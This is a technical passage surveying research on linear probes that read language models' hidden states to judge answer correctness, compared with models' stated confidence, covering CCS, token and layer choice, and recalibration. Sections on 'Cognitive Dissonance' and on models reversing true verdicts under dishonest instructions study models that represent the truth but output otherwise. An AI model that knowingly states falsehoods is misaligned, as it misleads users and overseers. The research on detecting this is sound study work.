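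### Finding a direction without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction without grading any answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on a clear yes/no question having exactly one right answer.

For each question, they wrote one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and saved a hidden state for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the training objective by detecting the word "Yes".

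The probe has the usual form and returns a probability of being true for each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of two losses added together:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the confidence loss, a probe could minimize the total by returning 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, a total of 0.05. Returning 0.5 for both gives losses of 0 and 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is "Yes".

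The total is zero both when p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 and when p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so training finds a direction without determining which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both orientations on the test set and kept the better one, so their evaluation used some label information.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports accuracy averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models were right 62.8% of the time when asked directly. Adjusting the threshold so that each model gave both possible answers equally often raised this to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore beat the adjusted-threshold answers by 4.0 points, slightly less than the 4.4 points gained by adjusting the threshold.

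Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% when it used hidden states from the part of the model that reads the prompt. With hidden states from the part that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own answers. They note that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it imitated the errors.

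EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later found that the performance of CCS varied greatly between runs, datasets and models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, its average AUROC was only 0.537. The direction it finds may also not represent knowledge, an objection that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses. CCS makes most sense when nobody can grade the answers, but logistic regression is better for measuring a gap on questions with known answers.

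### The last token of the question

A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the choice of token determines whether a probe can judge if a particular answer is correct or only if the model can answer the question. Kadavath and colleagues treated these as separate questions. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence at different times, writes the first as P(correct | question, reasoning, answer) and the second as P(correct | question).

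A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question can estimate only P(correct | question). If the model samples ten answers to a question, all ten get the same score because they share that hidden state. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer therefore ties, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the probe predicts question difficulty.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such probes on trivia questions. They compared them with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

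| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, so the probe may largely be predicting which questions are hard there. The probe did better on cities, which suggests the hidden state also holds information specific to the model that carries over to new topics. Neither method worked on the maths problems.

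The probe also gives some of its highest scores to questions the model gets wrong. For Mistral 7B, one of the highest scores on a wrongly answered question was for A. A. Milne's year of birth, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A high score was reasonable because the model has learned a good deal about famous people, but no probe applied to the question could catch an error the model made later, while answering.

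Di Cicco's probe also uses only the prompt, and long programming tasks tend to be harder. The number of tokens in the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then fitted a line that predicted each entry of the hidden state from the prompt's length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. Its AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, which rules out length as the main explanation for the probe's performance. Difficulty could still be the main explanation, because the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers and Di Cicco did not compare the probe with a classifier given the tier.

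Question difficulty may explain much of a probe's advantage, even when the probe is applied to the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested financial questions on which all eight sampled answers agreed. A probe on the question reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 and recovered most of the advantage of a probe on the answer.

### The exact answer tokens

A probe that judges a particular answer has to read a token that comes after the model has chosen that answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) defines exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct. The exact answer tokens in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." are the tokens of "Hartford".

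Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four models and ten datasets and let the models answer at any length. In Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe's AUROC was high right after the question, declined as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose a little again near the end. The pattern held for nearly all models and datasets. These are the AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models:

| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
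|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On trivia, the choice of token made a bigger difference for Mistral than for Llama, whose probe did almost as well on the last token of the response as on the exact answer. The choice also affects the baselines. A version of P(True) based on the exact answer reached 0.74 for Mistral on trivia, so a comparison that uses the best token only for the probe exaggerates the gap.

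Finding these tokens requires another language model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to locate them and reports 96.62% accuracy. It dropped the examples where five attempts failed, which may have removed the vaguest answers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* avoids the search by averaging the hidden states over the whole response, but this mixes the answer's hidden states with those of less relevant words.

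Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, which raised accuracy on all three datasets they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, such as those where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still regularly output a wrong one.

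The largest gains partly follow from how the groups were formed. Where the most common answer is wrong by definition, choosing by majority always fails, so no other rule can do worse. The gain over all questions is better evidence, but it has not been easy to repeat. When Xi and colleagues picked the answer with the highest probe score, they did about as well as by taking the most common answer, although their probe read a different token, one just before the answer.

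### The boundary between reasoning and answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and Xi and colleagues probe the hidden state at the last token before that answer begins. This state can draw on all the reasoning, which has usually settled on an answer by then. The probe can therefore give different scores to two attempts at the same question, which it couldn't do at the end of the question, before the reasoning starts.

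The scores differed mostly between questions. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral 3 8B, and the overall AUROC was higher by 0.07 to 0.24 on every dataset. Within a question, the probe did no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. A probe at the boundary is useful for estimating how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, but weak at telling its correct attempts at that question from its incorrect ones.

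*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses a probe to estimate confidence at any point in the reasoning, before the model has committed to a forecast. An early estimate may be for an answer that the model later abandons.

### The first token after the answer

For short answers, the line break after the answer is a good place to read the hidden state. The state there can reflect the whole answer but not any later request for a confidence rating. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked about as well on the token after the exact answer as on the answer's last token.

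Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) give another reason to choose the line break. They shifted hidden states in Gemma 3 27B along a direction for high or low confidence. Shifting them at the line break changed the confidence the model later stated, but shifting them at the next token had no effect. They avoided the answer's last token in most of their experiments because its hidden state represents the word itself as well as any judgment about it. A probe trained on that token might learn that certain names or numbers are usually right.

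The experiment covered stated confidence and answers of a few words. In a long response, the exact answer is often in the middle of a sentence, so the next token is just another word.

A researcher can train one probe on hidden states at the end of the question and another on states after the answer, then score both on the same test items. Saving the states at several tokens of a response takes little more effort than saving them at one. Kale did this and found that the probes on states after the answer had lower calibration error at most layers. If the later probe barely beats the earlier one, most of its lead over the model's stated judgment probably comes from detecting difficult questions.

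## Comparing the probe with the model's stated judgment

Once a researcher has a trained probe and a good baseline, they can compare the two by scoring the same answers with both and computing AUROC and ECE for each. The probe usually does better, by a margin that depends on the task and on whether the researcher also uses labelled answers to correct the model's stated confidence.

### Three kinds of disagreement

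The title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggests a kind of deception, in which the model represents the truth in its hidden states but outputs something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether that description is right.

They trained linear probes on the last layer of two older open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and used three sets of questions with two possible answers each. BoolQ contains yes/no questions based on search queries, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote. To get the model's own answer, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two options. These are the percentages of right answers. The last column is for a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities:

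| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by the probability that each method gave to the right answer, dividing the range at one third and two thirds:

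- Confabulation: the model gives the right answer less than one third, and the probe is unsure, with a probability between one third and two thirds.
- "Deception": the model gives the right answer less than one third, and the probe gives it more than two thirds.
- Heterogeneity: one method is confident in the right answer while the other is unsure, so each does better on some of the questions.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no". Counting only those two options, the right answer, "no", gets 0.22. The probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct, so this disagreement fits the "deception" pattern. Liu and colleagues kept the word because earlier papers had used it, and they do not claim that the models intend to mislead anyone.

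Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many cases in which the probe was wrong. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The models' answers on CREAK were hardly better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the results there.

They attribute most of the probe's advantage to calibration. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated, while the model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Often the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was close to undecided. That makes the probe a better guide to when the model is unreliable, but it doesn't mean the hidden state contains the right answer.

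On SciQ with GPT-J, the weighted average was 1.9 points more accurate than the probe alone, so here too the model's output probabilities contained information that the probe had missed.

### Hidden knowledge as a share of ranked pairs

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones may only track uncertainty, because a model can have signs that an answer is wrong without having the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge one question at a time, as the share K of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that a score ranks the right way round:

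K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Suppose the correct answers score 0.8 and 0.5, and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.5 against 0.6), so K is 5/6, or 0.83. If every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, K is 1 and the model has full knowledge of the fact, according to that score.

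K is almost the same as within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success.

In one case, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
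| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so it would reject both correct answers at the usual threshold. P(True) would accept wrong answers at that threshold, since it gives four answers more than 0.9. It also gives "Volvo Buses" the same score as "BMW Group".

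The full study used about 1,700 test questions about four kinds of fact: who is married to whom, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they are hard to guess and have a single answer. For each question, they collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, along with 1,000 sampled answers. Another language model graded the answers. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of the questions, the researchers added it. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was right, because these had no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

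They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer. For each question, they used one right and one wrong answer from the model. They used about 200 further questions to choose which layer to probe.

The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score (one based only on token probabilities) for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap was small because of it, since the other two scores were much further behind the probe. If Gekhman and colleagues had compared the probe only with the probability of generating each answer, they would have found far more "hidden" knowledge in Llama. They also tried stated confidence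 on several scales, but left it out because it did too poorly.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the added reference answer above every wrong answer. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2%. With six candidates, a random score would rank the right answer first one time in six, so how to interpret the 9% depends on how many different wrong answers each question had.

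The probe can only choose among answers that the model produces, which limits what a user can gain from it. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy was 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates.

### Comparisons from 2026

Four papers from 2026 compare probes with what newer models output. The table gives AUROC and ECE where possible. Kale reports the probe's improvement over stated confidence, averaged over five open models, so those rows show differences. *Causal Tongue-Tie* compares the share of correct answers instead.

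| Study | Model | Task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* (May) | eight models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | causal questions that contradict common sense | accuracy 0.350–0.525 | accuracy at least 0.969 | – | – |
| Kale (July) | five open models | facts | – | 0.10 higher | – | 0.17 lower |
| Kale (July) | five open models | maths | – | 0.07 higher | – | 0.06 lower |
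| Kale (July) | five open models | logic | – | 0.15 higher | – | 0.18 lower |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July) | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | forecasting | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July) | GLM-4.7-Flash | forecasting | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July) | GLM-4.5-Air | forecasting | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |
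| Xi and colleagues (September) | Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions (facts) | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Xi and colleagues (September) | Qwen3-14B | NQ-open (facts) | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| Xi and colleagues (September) | Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 0.729 | 0.857 | 0.085 | 0.030 |
| Xi and colleagues (September) | Qwen3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 0.828 | 0.127 | 0.089 |

The largest calibration gaps are on factual questions that the model mostly gets wrong. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178. On SimpleQA, a harder set, it answered 7% correctly and the ECE was 0.661, because its confidence fell much less than its accuracy. The probe's ECE rose only from 0.015 to 0.075, although its training labels all came from TriviaQA. Ministral 3 8B showed the same pattern, but on SimpleQA neither method separated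 its right answers from its wrong ones well (AUROC 0.531 for stated confidence and 0.628 for the probe).

These figures don't always cover the same answers, because Xi and colleagues evaluated each method only on the answers for which it produced a number. On NQ-open, 28% of Qwen3-14B's answers had no usable stated confidence, while the probe scored every answer.

Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.085 on MMLU because the model stated about 0.9 for almost every answer and is usually right on that test. The low ECE is therefore little evidence that the model can judge its own answers. The probe did better on both measures, but it missed firm misconceptions. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

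Kale trained the probes on about 1,080 labelled answers per domain. Their advantage over the model's stated confidence was smallest in maths, where the probe's ECE was only 0.01 lower before the model had worked on the problem. Kale also rebalanced the question sets, which can distort calibration, so the differences in AUROC are more reliable than those in ECE.

### Forecasts and answers that contradict common sense

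In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the models read news articles and predicted events. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further for this task, gave an average probability of about 50%, but about 37% of its forecasts came true. The probe ranked the forecasts no better than the model's stated probabilities did, so its only advantage was better calibration.

That probe was also more complex than the linear probes described earlier. It compresses each token's hidden state into two short lists of numbers and multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. It then averages the products over all tokens and takes a weighted sum of the averages. The probe for GLM-4.7-Flash was simpler and used the average hidden state. The one for GLM-4.5-Air learned which tokens to weight most.

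Both GLM probes had an AUROC about 0.1 higher than stated confidence. But a model sometimes writes down its answer or its probability partway through its reasoning, where a probe can pick it up. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (interval −0.006 to 0.111). The second interval includes zero, so the GLM-4.7-Flash probe may not have ranked forecasts any better than stated confidence. Only 423 of the 2,960 test forecasts were usable for GLM-4.7-Flash.

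The study also tested whether the probe's score and the stated probability of Eternis-Forecaster 8B moved together when the evidence changed. The researchers removed one news article from the prompt in 1,303 cases and added an invented one in 489. The rank correlation between the size of the change in the probe's score and in the stated probability was 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the forecast by more than five points, but the written reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation. The probe's score and the stated probability still moved in the same direction in 78.5% of those cases. This suggests that in this model the two mostly respond to the same evidence and differ in scale, which fits their equal AUROC.

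*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports the largest gap, though on an unusual task. Each prompt describes an invented world in which, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer, and asks a yes/no question about cause and effect. The right answer is the one that follows from the prompt, even when it contradicts common sense. The researchers trained a linear probe only on questions where the prompt and common sense agree, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions where they conflict. The probe got at least 96.9% right in every model. The models themselves answered correctly 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

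"Yes" was the right answer to 47.5% of the questions, so always giving the same answer would have scored about half. A bias toward one word therefore cannot explain the lowest scores. The researchers also passed the hidden states from the probe's layer straight to the model's output step. This gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the probe was not just reading an answer already encoded for output.

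In a trivia test, a wrong answer may only mean that the model never learned the fact. In this task, the prompt contains the needed information, so the experiment tests whether the model's answer follows the prompt or its earlier training. A large gap on this task doesn't imply a similar one on questions that depend on memory.

### Recalibrating the stated confidence

The probe learns from graded answers, so a fairer comparison also uses graded answers to correct the model's stated confidence. There are two common ways to do this.

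Platt scaling learns two numbers, a and c, from the labels and converts a stated confidence s into

p = sigmoid(a·log(s/(1 − s)) + c)

Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were correct, and merges neighbouring levels where a higher confidence would otherwise get a lower value.

Of the six answers scored at the start, the one with a stated confidence of 80 was wrong, one of the two at 90 was right, and two of the three at 95 were right. Isotonic regression therefore maps 80 to 0, 90 to 0.5 and 95 to 0.67. This lowers the ECE on these answers from 0.41 to 0, below the probe's 0.21. The ECE would be higher on new answers, but the example shows how much a few labels can improve calibration.

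The AUROC again stays at 0.72. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A strictly increasing function f preserves the order of confidences in every pair, so this share cannot change. ECE depends on the confidence values themselves, which f can change to match the share of right answers.

There are two small exceptions. Isotonic regression can give two levels the same value, which turns some wins or losses into ties and changes AUROC slightly. Fitting a separate function to each set of questions and then pooling the answers can also change the order of pairs from different sets.

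Xi and colleagues fitted both corrections to labelled TriviaQA answers and then applied them unchanged to other questions. The table gives their ECE for isotonic regression, the better of the two, together with a result from a different study that used Platt scaling:

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
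| Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of three other sets | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, several benchmarks | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.141 (0.072 recalibrated) |

On TriviaQA the correction removes the whole calibration gap. A researcher who tests only on the kind of question used for training therefore cannot attribute the probe's low ECE to the hidden states, because a few labels would have lowered the stated number's ECE just as much.

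On the other three sets, recalibration halves the ECE, but the probe's is still five times lower. The correction maps each stated confidence to how often answers at that confidence were right on TriviaQA. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 were right 80% of the time there, it converts every 95 to 0.80, including those on SimpleQA, where the model is right 7% of the time. The probe can do better because the hidden state differs between questions the model can answer and those it can't. But on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Xi and colleagues found that only the probe's ranking carried over, not its probabilities.

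The last row comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether people and AI models catch more errors together than alone. It compared several confidence signals for Qwen3.5-9B that a system could use to decide when to hand a question to a person. One was a linear probe that read the middle layer at the last token of the answer. Before Platt scaling, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence. After both were scaled, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.020, against 0.072 for the probe. Agreement among five sampled answers, which needs no hidden states, also had a lower ECE than the probe after scaling, at 0.037.

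The probe had a better (lower) Brier score than stated confidence both before scaling (0.198 versus 0.235) and after it (0.184 versus 0.198). Scaling reduced the gap from 0.037 to 0.014. The Brier score also depends on how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, so the remaining gap may reflect better ranking by the probe.

Shi and colleagues warn that a method can have a low ECE after scaling and still be poorly calibrated on individual benchmarks. Suppose a method gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and the model is right on 80% of one benchmark and 40% of another of the same size. Over both benchmarks, 60% of the answers are right and the ECE is 0, but it is 0.2 within each. For the confidence signals of three commercial models, they found an ECE after scaling of 0.04 to 0.09 over all benchmarks together, but 0.14 to 0.18 within single benchmarks. A stated confidence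 with an ECE of 0.020 could therefore still mislead someone who uses the model for only one task.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found a similar split between calibration and AUROC in a maths experiment. It tested two versions of Qwen3-8B on 580 answers to competition problems, after training the probes on easier problems. One version had been trained with a method that rewards well-calibrated confidence. Its recalibrated stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still had the higher AUROC, at 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, the model's token probabilities over the whole response. For the version without that training, the probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270.

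The gap in AUROC still needs explaining. It is around 0.1 for every model in the table with figures for both measures except Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which has no gap.

### What else the labels can do

Recalibration learns only two numbers or a step function with a few steps from the labels, while a probe learns thousands of weights. Part of the remaining gap in AUROC could therefore still come from the difference in supervision. To test this, a researcher can use the labels to train a method that can reorder the answers but doesn't use hidden states.

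Xi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four features of the model's output: the stated confidence, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, and the token probabilities. On TriviaQA this raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.858 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.669 to 0.770 for Ministral 3 8B. Some of what looks like hidden information can therefore be recovered from the output, given labels to learn how to combine the features. The gain transferred poorly to the other three datasets, where Qwen3-14B's AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.697 and Ministral's rose only from 0.636 to 0.673.

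Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on where the threshold lies. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the model's answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability. A model that leaned toward "Yes" on every question, but less when the right answer was "No", would have an accuracy of about half even though its probabilities ranked the questions perfectly. Moving the threshold would fix its answers without a probe. Burns and colleagues gained 4.4 points this way. The fairest test is to compute the AUROC of the Yes/No probabilities on the same 80 questions, and the public release of *Causal Tongue-Tie* includes those probabilities and the probe's scores.

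The supervision also differs in Gekhman and colleagues' study. Recalibration can't help the external scores, because K depends only on how a score ranks the answers. But the probe learned from labelled answers about the same four kinds of fact as the test questions. The researchers kept the tested facts out of its training, so it couldn't memorise the answers, but it could still have learned, for example, what a typical record label looks like.

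In the most demanding check of this kind, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question and answer pairs and compared its answers with a probe on the original model. With comparable supervision, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe was 1.7 points better on BoolQ. This doesn't show that the original model could have given those answers, since fine-tuning may have taught it new facts as well as new ways of answering. Separating the two requires training that changes only the stated confidence, which Xi and colleagues attempted in their retraining experiment.

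## Finding the layers where the probe works best

Most of the probe scores in these comparisons come from a single layer that researchers chose from several dozen. A careless choice can make the probe's advantage over the model's stated judgments look bigger than it is. The layer's position also matters because it bears on whether the probe picks up information the model could put into words.

### One probe per layer

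In a layer sweep, a researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, scores all the probes on validation questions, and picks the layer whose probe scores highest. The researcher then scores only that probe on the test questions.

Xi and colleagues tested probes at all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B and all 34 of Ministral 3 8B. At each layer, they tried eleven penalty strengths and two inputs: the hidden state, and the output of the feed-forward network before the model adds it to the token's vector. They ranked the combinations using only TriviaQA validation questions. The hidden state at layer 24 ranked highest for Qwen3-14B, and the feed-forward output at layer 20 ranked highest for Ministral.

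It was a narrow win. In each model, 40 combinations came within 0.005 of the best Brier score on the validation questions, too close to tell apart. Xi and colleagues looked up the worst test result among those 40. These are the ECEs for Qwen3-14B:

| Test questions | Chosen probe | Worst of the 40 near-ties | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.436 |
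| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.661 |

The probe beats stated confidence with any of these choices, but the gap varies a lot. On EntityQuestions, the chosen probe's ECE is 38 times lower than that of stated confidence, while the worst of the nearly tied probes has an ECE about seven times lower.

### Choosing the layer on the test questions

If a researcher skips the validation step and reports the layer with the best test score, luck inflates the reported score. Suppose the probes on all 40 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 500 answers, half of them right. Each layer's measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would on average be 2.16 standard errors too high, and the researcher would report about 0.84.

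The errors aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and every probe sees the same test answers. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of r, the excess is smaller:

excess ≈ 2.16 × standard error × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the excess is about 0.014 on 500 answers. On 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.044 and the excess is 0.03, nearly a third of the AUROC gap of around 0.1 that many of the comparisons found. The model's stated judgment gets no such boost if the researcher scores only one version of it.

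Ghosh and colleagues report an extreme case of a probe doing well on the questions used to choose its layer and badly on new ones. They trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would be consistent, and used a separate set of questions to find the first layer where this worked. For their smallest model on hard maths problems, the probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.708 on the 16 questions used to find it, but 0.33 on the 12 test questions, which is worse than guessing. They advise readers to treat that result as noise.

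Information about the test can also leak less obviously, through the validation questions used to choose a probe. An earlier version of the paper by Xi and colleagues ranked the probes partly on validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open, two of the sets meant to test whether the probe works on new kinds of question. When they redid the ranking without those questions, the choice for Qwen3-14B stayed the same, but Ministral's probe moved from layer 21 to layer 20. Its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions and hardly changed on NQ-open.

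### What a coarse grid misses

Kale trained probes only at every eighth layer, a gap of 20% of the depth of Qwen3-14B and 25% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B. In the full sweep by Xi and colleagues, the best results for Qwen3-14B came from layers 21 to 27. Probing layers 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 would include one of those layers, but probing layers 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 would include none and would understate the strength of the model's signal.

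Kale found the lowest calibration error around layers 16 to 24, and often higher error in the final layers. This location is rough, partly because the curves average five models by layer number, although the models have between 32 and 64 layers. Layer 24 is 75% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only 38% of the way through Qwen3-32B. The curves also mark the layer with the lowest error on the test questions, which is fine for describing where the signal is but makes the error at that layer look a little too low. For the comparison with stated confidence, Kale chose the layer by validation error.

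The choice of depths to probe matters even more for finding where a signal first appears. Ghosh and colleagues defined this onset as the first depth at which a probe on the question's last token reaches an AUROC of 0.65. They originally planned to probe at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% depth. Every onset fell at 25, 50 or 75%, and onsets for reasoning problems came on average 14 percentage points of depth later than those for factual questions.

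They then repeated the sweep at 21 depths, five percentage points apart. A finer grid gives a noisy curve more chances to cross the threshold, so they required two neighbouring depths to pass. Nine of the 11 factual tests now had their onset at 5%, in the first or second layer. The coarse grid could only have recorded these onsets as 25%. The average onset was 7% for facts and 28% for reasoning.

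A probe can improve after an early onset. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about well-known subjects, the AUROC was 0.796 at layer 1 and 0.879 at the best layer. An early onset may also reflect the wording of the question rather than anything the model has computed. In nine of the 11 factual tests, the probe at the onset did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

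### Where the reported peaks lie

Studies by Kale and by Xi and colleagues probed the correctness of the model's own answers, while two others looked at the truth of statements that the researchers supplied.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models a statement and told them to assess it honestly, dishonestly, or without specifying either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly obeyed, and on simple affirmative statements its verdict matched the truth 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% of the time under the dishonest one. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B under all three instructions. On statements joined by "and" or "or", and on less tidy factual claims, Llama's peak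 moved to layer 16.

Long and colleagues suggest that the model represents the facts correctly in the middle layers and reverses its answer later. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results can't settle this. Under the dishonest instruction, the label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe can predict it either from the truth, by reversing the sign of its weights, or directly from the planned answer. These peaks may therefore reflect the planned answer rather than the truth.

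In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tested whether the direction for truth stays the same when the prompt includes a relevant passage. They told the model to either support or refute each statement, with and without the passage. At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted the hidden state that led to a false completion from the one that led to a true completion. This gave one truth vector with the passage and one without, and they measured the angle between them. At 90 degrees, neither vector has any component along the other, and a smaller angle means that more of the direction carries over.

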